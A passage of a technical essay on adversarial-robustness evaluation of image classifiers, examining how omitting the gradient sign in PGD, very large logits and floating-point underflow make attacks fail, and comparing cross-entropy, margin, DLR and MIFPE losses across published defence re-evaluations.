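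Raising α only partly solves the problem. In the 40-step example, a pixel with a gradient of 0.00001 would need a step size of 250 to use its budget. That step size would move a pixel with a gradient of 0.5 by 125, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1, and projection would pull it back to the edge of its budget. Once $\alpha |g_i|$ exceeds 2ε, every raw step ends at that edge, as a sign step of size 2ε would. A step size large enough for the confident images therefore turns the attack into a crude sign attack on all the others.

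Averaging the loss over a batch can shrink raw steps further. Attack code usually processes many images at once, and PyTorch's cross-entropy function returns their mean loss by default, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images in the batch. In a batch of 100, the gradient of 0.5 becomes 0.005, and the pixel moves only 0.002 in 40 steps, a fiftieth of its budget. An image's measured robustness then depends on the batch size. Splitting 1,000 images into batches of 128 leaves 104 in the last batch, and those images get steps 23% longer than the rest.

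Taking the sign of the gradient removes the effect of batch size and any other positive scaling factor. L2 normalisation also does this if the code computes a separate norm for each image. If the code instead divides by the norm of the whole batch's gradient, images the model classifies confidently still get very small steps.

### A detector built on unsigned steps

The best-known case of a missing sign comes from a defence that tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) started from two properties of natural images: random noise rarely changes their label, but a gradient attack can change it within a few steps. They expected adversarial images to lack at least one of these properties.

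Their detector tests each property. In the noise test, it adds Gaussian noise to the image and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. In the step test, it runs PGD on the image and counts the steps until the label changes, once with a chosen target class and once with any other class allowed. It rejects the image if any of these measurements is above a threshold. An ordinary adversarial image lies just across the decision boundary, so noise tends to push it back, and the noise test catches it. An attacker can avoid this detection by moving the image deeper into the wrong class, but PGD then needs more steps to bring it out, and the step test should catch it.

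Yu and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier protected by this detector, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. In one experiment, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and the thresholds allowed the detector to wrongly reject 10% of clean images. The detector caught 91.5% of the attack images made with cross-entropy and 67.8% of those made with the margin loss.

These success rates made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious when they re-examined the defence, because in their experience the two losses usually give success rates that differ by at most a few percentage points. They checked the experiment and the code for anything unusual. The released code used its own version of PGD instead of an attack library's, and did not take the sign of the gradient or normalise it in any other way.

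They attributed the gap to the sizes of the gradients. The cross-entropy gradient often has a length of $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident, but its length can reach 1 when the top two classes are almost equally likely. The length of the margin gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. A fixed step size can therefore work throughout a margin attack but not throughout a cross-entropy attack.

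Yu and colleagues replied that they had intended PGD not to take the sign of the gradient. Their paper supports this, since it describes PGD as an attack that uses cross-entropy and clips the image to the allowed range, and it lists attacks that use the sign separately. They add in a footnote that some authors use the name PGD for repeated FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues say that the paper does not define PGD. This is slightly unfair, but most readers of the paper's results tables would have assumed the usual sign step.

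### How well the missing sign explains the gap

Neither paper reruns the comparison with the sign restored and everything else unchanged. The diagnosis is based on the code and the sizes of the gradients, and some details in the original paper make it less certain.

Yu and colleagues say they used Adam for all their attacks. Adam is an optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Like taking the sign, this removes most of the gradient's scale, so a small gradient should not slow the attack much. Extremely small entries could still slow it, because Adam adds a constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the divisor. A gradient of length $10^{-5}$ spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input has entries of about $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$, small enough for that constant to matter. Tramèr and colleagues do not discuss Adam in their account of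 the defence.

Yu and colleagues also report that the margin attack took images much farther past the boundary than the cross-entropy attack did. On ImageNet, the targeted step test ran for an average of 3.5 seconds on images from the margin attack and 1.1 seconds on images from the cross-entropy attack. An image farther past the boundary is more likely to pass the noise test, so the margin attack might have done better even if both attacks had moved at the same speed. But the missing sign could also have contributed to the difference in distance, since the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy attack shrinks once the target class has the highest score.

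The gap was unstable across the paper's other experiments. The percentages below are the shares of attacked images that the detector missed while wrongly rejecting 10% of clean images. The learning rate is Adam's step size, and an "informed" attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it.

| Experiment | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uninformed, budget 0.1 | 8.5% | 32.2% |
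| ImageNet, uninformed, budget 0.03 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet, informed, targeted, learning rate 0.01 | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, informed, untargeted, learning rate 0.01 | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10, informed, learning rate 0.001 | 3.4% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, informed, learning rate 0.1 | 81.3% | 43.2% |

The margin loss was not consistently better. On CIFAR-10, a learning rate 100 times as large took the cross-entropy attack from almost complete failure to a clear lead. Unnormalised gradients would explain this sensitivity to step size, but it is hard to be sure they caused it. The informed attacker optimised a sum of four terms, and the step size may also have changed the balance between them.

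I would therefore put the conclusion a bit more cautiously than the usual retelling does.

The code omitted the sign, which is a plausible cause of the gap, but neither group measured how much it contributed.

### How the omission weakened the defence

The detector's own step test also used PGD without taking the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues considered this more worrying than the flaw in the attack, because the detector relies on the number of steps to measure the image's distance from the boundary.

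With sign steps of size α, no pixel can move by more than Kα in K steps, so the number of steps needed to cross the decision boundary is a rough measure of L-infinity distance. Without the sign, that number also depends on the classifier's confidence. In the two-class model above, multiplying every logit by 5 leaves the boundary where it was, and a sign attack needs as many steps as before to reach it. But if an image's true class led by 2 logits, the lead becomes 10, and an attack that uses the raw cross-entropy gradient needs about 105 times as many steps.

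The settings for the untargeted step test are consistent with this. The test used a step size of 0.2, a budget of 0.03 and up to 1,000 steps. A sign step of 0.2 would be almost seven times the budget, so the step size only makes sense for small, unnormalised gradients. Yu and colleagues say they needed different settings for this test because the classifier's probabilities were saturated, meaning very close to 0 or 1.

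Clean ImageNet images took an average of 4.5 seconds in the untargeted step test, and adversarial images took less than 0.25 seconds. The defence expected the opposite result, with clean images changing label quickly. The threshold had to be high to avoid rejecting too many clean images, so the untargeted test caught almost none of the targeted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have been more effective if it had used the sign of the gradient, but they leave that experiment to the reader.

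They broke the detector with a different attack. They ran 100 steps of PGD, using the sign of the gradient, to produce an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between that image and the original for a point far enough from the boundary to withstand noise and close enough to pass the step test. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. Because this attack differs from the original ones in much more than the sign, we can infer little from its success about how much the sign alone would have changed.

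The missing sign also affected a comparison with adversarial training. Yu and colleagues compared their detector's 84.0% detection rate under 50 steps of PGD with the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier under 20 steps. They acknowledge that detection and accuracy are different measures, but the attacks also differed, because only Mądry and colleagues used sign steps.

NeurIPS 2019 accepted the paper and published three reviews of it. None of the reviewers asked how the PGD attack scaled its gradient, though one observed that robustness can vary greatly from one attack to another and asked for tests with more attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

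### What the sign throws away

A drawback of taking the sign is that it treats a pixel that strongly affects the loss the same as one that barely affects it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, point out that with two pixels the sign allows only eight directions of movement. Four of those require one entry of the gradient to be exactly zero, so usually only the other four occur in practice. If the gradient is (10, 0.1), the sign step is about 44 degrees away from it.

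Larger images have far more sign patterns available, but the angle between the gradient and its sign remains substantial. Its cosine is $\|g\|_1 / (\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2)$ for a gradient g over n pixel values. If the entries of g follow a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine is about 0.80, which gives an angle of 37 degrees. The sign step is still the steepest under an L-infinity limit, but only when the step is small. Over a whole run, a direction closer to the gradient may lead to a better final image.

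Yuan and colleagues multiply the gradient by a scaling factor instead of taking its sign. The factor is either fixed or chosen by a small neural network for each image and step. They report higher success rates, particularly against classifiers other than the one that supplied the gradients. With a fixed factor, their basic update is the same as a raw-gradient step. They also combine the scaling factor with a momentum method that first divides each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values. This removes the gradient's overall scale but keeps the relative sizes of its entries, so an attack can drop the sign and still normalise.

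*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) proposes a compromise between the sign and the raw gradient. Taking the sign rescales each entry using only the current gradient, and the paper suggests using all the gradients so far, as the optimiser AdaGrad does. AdaGrad divides each entry by the square root of the sum of its squares so far. The first step is then the same as a sign step, and if the gradient stays constant, step $t$ has length $\alpha / \sqrt{t}$. A constant factor in the gradient, such as the batch size, still cancels.

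### Raw Gradient Descent

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated why removing the sign usually weakens an L-infinity attack, and found a way to make unsigned steps competitive. They attribute the weakness to the projection as well as the small steps. Projection after every step clips any perturbation that exceeds the budget, so a pixel with a very large gradient and one with a just sufficient gradient end up with perturbations of the same size. The attack therefore loses the magnitude information that removing the sign was meant to keep.

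Their method, Raw Gradient Descent (RGD), stores a hidden change δ that may exceed the budget. At each step it clips a copy of δ, computes the gradient at the clipped image, and adds that gradient to the unclipped δ:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \nabla L\big(x + \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]}(\delta_t)\big)$$

If the code only deletes the sign, it adds the gradient to the clipped change, whereas RGD adds it to a hidden, unclipped value. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, and an unchanged pixel's next three updates are +20, −5 and −5. With only the sign deleted, the pixel's change is 8, then 3, then −2. Under RGD, the hidden value is 20, then 15, then 10, so the two weaker gradients don't outweigh the first and the visible change stays at 8.

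RGD behaves partly like an attack that adds up the gradients and then takes the sign. If its hidden change starts at zero, that change equals α times the sum of all the gradients so far. Wherever its absolute value exceeds the budget ε, clipping reduces it to ε times the sign of the sum.

Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255:

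| | Sign | Sign deleted | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy after 1 step | 65.5% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| After 3 steps | 46.7% | 46.7% | 45.1% |
| After 7 steps | 43.2% | 44.5% | 42.9% |
| Pixel values at the edge of the budget after 7 steps | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

The two unsigned methods were ahead after one step, but this is not a comparison with FGSM, because the sign attack had moved only 32% of the pixel values to the edge of the budget by then. The sign attack also started from a random point, while the unsigned methods started from the original image, since Yang and colleagues chose the starting point that worked best for each method.

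They support their explanation with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. It limits how much the loss can rise in a single step, and the limit is higher when the pixels change more and when the loss is already high. They conclude that the sign helps because it moves more pixels to the edge of the budget. That is plausible, but the theorem shows only that a small change cannot raise the loss much, not that a large change will.

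The same ranking mostly held in 19 further tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all with seven steps. RGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the sign attack in 17 tests and tied in the other two, but the largest difference was 1.15 percentage points. Simply deleting the sign raised the measured robust accuracy by up to 4.9 points, but lowered it slightly in four tests.

These differences are much smaller than the gap in the detector experiment, probably in part because Yang and colleagues tuned the step size for every method, trying values from 0.2ε to 2ε for the sign attack and from 1 to 30,000 or more for the unsigned ones. Deleting the sign while keeping a step size such as 2/255 would make the attack far weaker. Adversarially trained classifiers also tend to be less confident, which makes it easier for one step size to suit most images.

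Their results for conventionally trained classifiers fit this explanation. In an experiment on transferring adversarial images between classifiers, they attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The sign attack succeeded on 98.8% of images, RGD on 98.2%, and the attack without the sign on 79.0%. On ImageNet with the same budget, the figures were 99.97%, 99.3% and 96.7%. They may have chosen the step sizes with transfer in mind, so the unsigned attacks could perhaps have done better on the original classifier.

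The transfer results also give only mixed support to the claim that unsigned gradients produce more transferable images. When Yang and colleagues tested their ImageNet images on a second ordinary classifier, the sign attack fooled it 54.5% of the time, but only 24.3% with the sign deleted, while RGD fooled it 59.4% of the time. The benefit that Yuan and colleagues report may therefore depend on how they chose the scaling factor or on the momentum methods they combined it with.

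RGD's advantage over the sign attack shrinks as the number of steps grows from 5 to 20. Yang and colleagues also tried RGD inside APGD-CE, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which uses cross-entropy and adjusts its step size during the run. Replacing the first two of its 100 steps with RGD steps lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.33 percentage points across 11 classifiers.

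## Confident models, large logits and rounding errors

The sign step moves a pixel just as far for a gradient of 0.00000001 as for one of 0.5, because both have the same sign. But the sign of zero is zero, so a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not move. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the whole cross-entropy gradient can round to zero when a classifier's logits are large enough. Even before that point, rounding can distort the gradient enough to flip some of its signs.

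### Two thresholds in 32-bit arithmetic

Softmax code usually subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before taking exponentials. This keeps large numbers from overflowing but does not protect small ones. Suppose there are two classes and the true class leads by Δ logits. The code then computes

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

and the cross-entropy gradient is $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + p_2 \nabla_x z_2$. In exact arithmetic, the two coefficients have the same size and opposite signs.

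The smallest 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012. Once Δ passes about 17, $e^{-\Delta}$ is less than half the gap between those two numbers, so $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to 1 and so does $p_y$. The coefficient $p_y - 1$ becomes zero, and the true class drops out of the gradient. The other coefficient stays nonzero until Δ reaches about 104, because 32-bit numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1.

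Between these two thresholds, a sign attack still takes full-sized steps, but they may go in the wrong direction. Suppose Δ is 20 and the image has two pixels, with $\nabla_x z_y = (-3, 4)$ and $\nabla_x z_2 = (1, 2)$. The attack should follow $\nabla_x (z_2 - z_y) = (4, -2)$, which lowers the second pixel. But the computed gradient is missing the true-class term and points along (1, 2), so the attack raises that pixel instead. Raising it increases the true-class logit $z_y$ twice as much as the rival logit $z_2$.

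The errors begin slightly below the first threshold. At Δ = 16.5, the coefficient $p_y - 1$ should be about $-6.8 \times 10^{-8}$, but the nearest value the code can produce is about $-1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 75% too large in magnitude.

Both thresholds depend on the number format:

| Format | Gap at which p_y rounds to 1 | Gap at which the other probability vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
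| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 |

The values in the last column come from Yu and Xu (2023), *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the same values. Each value marks the smallest positive number in its format. Rounding to the nearest number raises the 32-bit limit to about 104. Croce and Hein put the smallest usable exponent at roughly −127 in base 2, which corresponds to a gap of about 88. This is closer to the limit on systems that treat the very smallest numbers as zero.

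With more classes, the thresholds shift a little because several small exponentials can add up to a sum large enough to affect the result. Backpropagation also multiplies these tiny coefficients by the network's weights, so some entries of the image gradient may reach zero earlier.

### How logits become so large

The classic case is defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. This defence divides the classifier's logits by a temperature T during training but not when the classifier is in use, which makes the inputs to the softmax T times as large. The probabilities of the wrong classes and the gradient usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the optimiser in an existing attack stopped without making progress. Dividing the logits by T again restored the gradient.

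Using the logits directly did not fix every attack. Another older method, which changes a few pixels at a time, also failed on distilled networks in the version that used logits. Carlini and Wagner explain that it gave too much weight to very unlikely classes. Distillation magnified small variations in those classes' logits until the attack no longer changed any pixels.

Ordinary training can produce large logits too. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, point out that large weights increase the gaps between logits, especially when training does not penalise large weights. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained without such a penalty, they found that many images that survived an attack had a cross-entropy below $10^{-8}$.

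Their preferred remedy was to keep cross-entropy but aim it at the second most likely class, which generally worked better than dividing the logits by a constant. The reason is easy to see from the gradient. To make a class t more likely, the attack maximises $\log p_t$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \nabla_x z_t - \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

If $p_y$ has rounded to 1 and all the other probabilities to 0, the targeted attack's gradient is exactly $\nabla_x (z_t - z_y)$. When $t$ is the class other than $y$ with the largest logit, this is the gradient of the logit margin, so the rounding that makes the untargeted attack fail has almost no effect on the targeted one.

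Lee and Chandrakasan tested the correction on images that had survived the usual attacks, with a budget of 4/255. Where the attack used random starts, they kept the total number of attempts the same as in the baseline. For a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, accuracy fell from 28.7% to 9.9% under FGSM and from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD. For a larger network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it fell from 19.8% to 3.4% under FGSM and from 2.0% to 0.4% under PGD. PGD had already broken these networks, so the correction mattered mostly for FGSM, which uses only one gradient.

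Penalising large weights reduced the problem but did not remove it. On the first small network, the correction lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.7 percentage points without the penalty and by 4.5 points with it.

### One classifier with four scales

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of sign PGD on 1,000 test images, using cross-entropy and a budget of 0.031. They then repeated the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

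When the logits were not divided, almost every gradient entry was zero for the correctly classified images, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

This classifier needs such large factors. Yu and Xu measured the gap between its two largest logits and found that most gaps exceeded the 32-bit threshold, with some reaching about 25,000. A gap of 10,000 is still 1,000 after division by 10, and 100 after division by 100. Only division by 1,000 brings it down to 10, where $p_y$ is 0.99995 and 32-bit arithmetic works well. Using 64-bit arithmetic would not have helped with such an image, because 10,000 is also far above 744.

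Croce and Hein's results on the full test set show how large the error can be. The classifier labels 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts reduced accuracy only to 78.94%, and the result was the same for step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum. This would be expected if the gradient were zero, since changing the step size would then have no effect. The small drop from 81.3% presumably came from the random starting points and from a few images with ordinary logit gaps. With the margin loss, the same attack reduced accuracy to between 40.3% and 42.3%.

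Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.2%, so the large logits did not inflate their own claim. But anyone who re-tests the classifier, or compares it with others, using standard cross-entropy PGD could overestimate its robustness.

### Two defences with abnormal scores

Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in a defence that replaces the usual training loss. Its network maps an image to a feature vector $g(x)$. Each class $i$ has a fixed centre $\mu_i$ in feature space, chosen according to a Max-Mahalanobis distribution. Training pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre.

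The original evaluation used the negative distances to the centres as logits in its cross-entropy attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, a gap well past both 32-bit thresholds. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. This was worrying because the division changes no predictions and so should not have made the attack stronger.

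They then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class,

$$\|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

trying each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Much of the defence's apparent robustness therefore remained after the rescaling. The final attack changed the loss and also tried several targets, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

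Tramèr and colleagues leave readers to find out whether the margin loss would have been enough. Croce and Hein's results suggest that it would. On what appears to be the same defence, their PGD attack with a step of ε/4 left accuracy at 85.7% with cross-entropy and 0.5% with the margin loss. This is only a rough answer, because the two groups' cross-entropy results, 24% and 85.7%, are too far apart for both their attacks and their models to have been identical.

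Another defence lost its gradient through a chain of unnecessary operations. It gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The classifier then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the combined predictions. This is meant to prevent an attacker from corrupting enough digits at once to change the result.

The reported results already looked suspicious because accuracy was nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image the same flat grey, so accuracy should have been no better than guessing. The defence's paper had presented the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy dropped quickly as the budget grew.

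Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The code combined these values into class scores, took their logarithm and applied a softmax, and cross-entropy then took another logarithm. In exact arithmetic, the exponentials in the softmax undo the first logarithm. On a computer, however, a score can round to zero, which makes its logarithm minus infinity. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid also returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 17, and its gradient there is zero.

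They removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. This reduced accuracy to below 20% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the 57% the defence had reported. Changing only the final loss might not have been enough, because gradients would still have had to pass through the saturated sigmoids.

The rest of the improvement came from running more attacks and checking every step. The attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes five times, and an image counted as broken if any of the 100 steps fooled the classifier. Accuracy then fell below 5%.

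### Choosing a scale for the logits

Dividing the logits by a constant T is the simplest fix, but it changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. As T grows, every class probability approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the gradient then puts a weight of −0.9 on the true class and +0.1 on each wrong class. The attack mostly lowers the true class's logit and no longer concentrates on a promising wrong class.

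*Logit Margin Matters* derives the same limit for targeted attacks on ImageNet. When T is large, the cross-entropy gradient is approximately 1/T times the gradient of a loss that uses only the target's logit. The factor 1/T doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient.

Attacks on some classifiers work better with larger logits instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) re-tested a defence that gives some images more weight than others during adversarial training. Multiplying the logits by 10 inside the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%. The evaluators then tested the resulting images on the unmodified classifier.

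*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* attributes this to a stronger gradient that gets past the defence. It cites an experiment in which a larger α left fewer zeros in the gradient. This looks like Croce and Hein's experiment, but they divide the logits by α, whereas this attack multiplies them by α. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign would also not benefit from a larger gradient unless the original had rounded to zero. A better explanation is that larger logits shift the weight in cross-entropy towards the highest-scoring wrong class, which makes the attack behave more like one that uses the margin loss.

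Rescaling is therefore useful only within a range of scales, which differs between classifiers. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied one model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that its accuracy under PGD changed markedly. An evaluator who rescales should try several factors and keep the lowest accuracy.

### The margin loss and the DLR loss

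The margin loss contains no exponentials, so a large gap between logits does not make its gradient vanish. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, fixes a PGD attack by changing only its loss, to a difference of logits, and ends with a robust accuracy of 0.00.

Multiplying every logit by a constant c > 0 has no effect on a margin attack that uses only the sign of the gradient. The strongest rival stays the same, and the margin gradient is multiplied by c without changing its sign, so from the same starting point the attack takes the same steps. This is also true of APGD, which decides when to halve its step size by checking whether the loss has risen, because multiplying the loss by c does not affect whether it rises.

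Croce and Hein nevertheless gave scale as a reason to go beyond the margin. They wrote that an extreme rescaling could "in principle" mask its gradient, and proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a constant changes both by the same factor, which cancels. If the first class is correct, the loss is −6/7 for logits of (8, 2, 1) and −30/35, which is also −6/7, for (40, 10, 5). The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right, and is positive only when it is wrong. It is defined only for three or more classes, because it uses the third-largest logit.

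The argument about scale is correct for raw-gradient steps but does not apply to sign steps in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding could make scale matter for sign steps, but only if the constant were extreme. Rounding a gradient entry of 0.01 to zero in 32-bit arithmetic would require multiplying the logits by about $10^{-43}$.

A scale that varies with the image would be a better reason to use DLR. Suppose a defence multiplies the logits by a positive factor c(x). The gradient of the margin loss becomes

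$$c(x)\,\nabla_x L_{\text{margin}} + L_{\text{margin}}\,\nabla_x c(x)$$

and the second term can turn it in a different direction. DLR cancels c(x) at every image, so its gradient does not change.

The denominator also gives DLR a different direction from the margin. Take a correctly classified image, number the classes by the size of their logits, and let r be the ratio $(z_1 - z_2)/(z_1 - z_3)$. Then

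$$\nabla_x L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{1}{z_1 - z_3}\Big(\nabla_x z_2 - (1 - r)\nabla_x z_1 - r \nabla_x z_3\Big)$$

For the logits (8, 2, 1), r is 0.86. DLR puts a weight of 1 on raising the largest wrong logit, 0.86 on lowering the third-largest logit, and only 0.14 on lowering the true class's logit. Near the decision boundary, r approaches zero and the gradient direction approaches that of the margin loss. Croce and Hein describe DLR as favoring images where the top two classes are close together and the third is well behind.

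Depending on the classifier, this preference can help or hurt. Croce and Hein ran PGD with both losses, again with 100 steps and five restarts:

| Classifier | Loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | Margin | 40.4% | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | DLR | 57.5% | 52.0% | 44.6% |
| Wang and Zhang | Margin | 66.5% | 65.9% | 56.7% |
| Wang and Zhang | DLR | 54.8% | 49.0% | 35.2% |

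Of the two classifiers, the one by Atzmon and colleagues has the badly scaled logits, yet the margin loss beats DLR on it at every step size. DLR has a large advantage on the other classifier, which comes from a different defence, but a constant scale cannot explain that advantage because both attacks use only the sign of the gradient. The change in gradient direction is the likelier cause in both cases.

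Some attacks do not use a surrogate loss. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes one that estimates the location of the decision boundary using the differences between logits and the gradients of those differences. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels, and the paper proves that neither rescaling nor shifting the logits changes the image the attack returns.

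### A separate scale for every image

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but made the rescaling automatic. Their loss, called MIFPE for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", is

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = L_{\text{CE}}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

where Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits and T is about 1. The code treats Δ as a constant when it takes the gradient. Every image then has a leading gap of T at every step, far from both thresholds, however large its original logits were.

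The comparison of the losses used 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a decreasing step size. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, from ensembles of attacks with at least 4,900 steps. All three classifiers are for CIFAR-10. TRADES and hypersphere embedding are variants of adversarial training.

| Classifier | Gap between top two logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
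|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | Mostly above 103 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | Below 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Hypersphere embedding | Below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |

On the first classifier, MIFPE completely repairs the underflow but has no real advantage over the margin loss. Yu and Xu argue that ignoring most of the logits weakens the margin and DLR losses, particularly when floating-point error is the main reason robustness is overestimated. This classifier is the clearest example of such an overestimate, yet the margin loss came within 0.01 points of a loss that uses every logit.

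MIFPE does better on the other two classifiers, whose gaps are too small for underflow. Yu and Xu attribute this to ordinary rounding error. They ran many attacks, each holding the scaled gap at a different fixed value, T. In 16-bit arithmetic, the relative error in the gradient was smallest near T = 1, where the attack was also strongest.

Yu and Xu's own test of precision makes the rounding-error explanation doubtful. They repeated the attacks in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the results followed a similar pattern except for the point where underflow sets in. The accuracy measured with ordinary PGD hardly changed. If rounding were the main obstacle, 64-bit arithmetic should have removed most of it, since its rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller than those of 32-bit arithmetic. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a practical solution.

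A change of direction would explain the results better. Dividing by Δ also changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes, spreading the weight more evenly when the true class is far ahead and concentrating it on the strongest wrong class near the boundary. With logits of 8 for the true class and 2 and 1 for the wrong ones, ordinary cross-entropy gives the wrong classes weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and MIFPE gives them 0.54 and 0.46. Near the boundary, with logits of (3, 2.9, 1), the ordinary weights are 0.87 and 0.13, while MIFPE puts practically all the weight on the class with logit 2.9.

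This also fits the way the attacks failed. On images where only MIFPE succeeded, the cross-entropy attack quickly brought the true class's lead close to zero and then stalled, while MIFPE crossed the boundary. Yu and Xu attribute the stall to rounding error that grows near the boundary, but an attack whose gradient is still split among several rival classes could stall in the same place. Running MIFPE's changing scale in 64-bit arithmetic alongside ordinary cross-entropy would help separate the two explanations.

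*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* replaces the fixed T with a value calculated from the logits. In one of its cases, T is at least 1 and can rise until the probability of a chosen class would round to zero. Calculating such a scaling factor takes almost no computation, so an evaluator can add it to a cross-entropy attack without running fewer steps.

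## Which loss finds more adversarial examples when the attack is implemented correctly

When the attack uses sign steps and the logits are moderate in size, the two losses differ only in the direction of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues say their success rates usually differ by a few percentage points at most, and later tests on 54 classifiers mostly support this. The margin loss usually finds more adversarial examples, with a median lead of 1.4 percentage points, and attacks that combine the two losses tend to find more than either alone.

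### Cross-entropy against the plain margin

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) compared the two losses on 25 robust classifiers from RobustBench. Each attack took 100 sign steps of ε/4 and started from the unaltered image, so it involved no randomness. Xie and colleagues made the same comparison on 29 other classifiers, also with 100 steps. In the table, a positive lead means that the margin loss left a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy.

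| Tests | Classifiers | Margin stronger on | Median lead (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antoniou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 13 | 1.23 | −1.16 to 6.27 |
| Antoniou and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 6 | 2.48 | 0.47 to 4.80 |
| Antoniou and colleagues, ImageNet | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 to 2.18 |
| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 2.01 | 0.06 to 5.44 |
| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 | 2.82 | 1.11 to 4.47 |
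| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet | 11 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.21 to 7.76 |

The lead exceeds three points on nine of the 54 classifiers and five points on three. One of those three was trained with geometry-aware adversarial training. Its small logits probably make cross-entropy spread its weight over too many wrong classes, as they do on Yu and Xu's hypersphere-embedding classifier.

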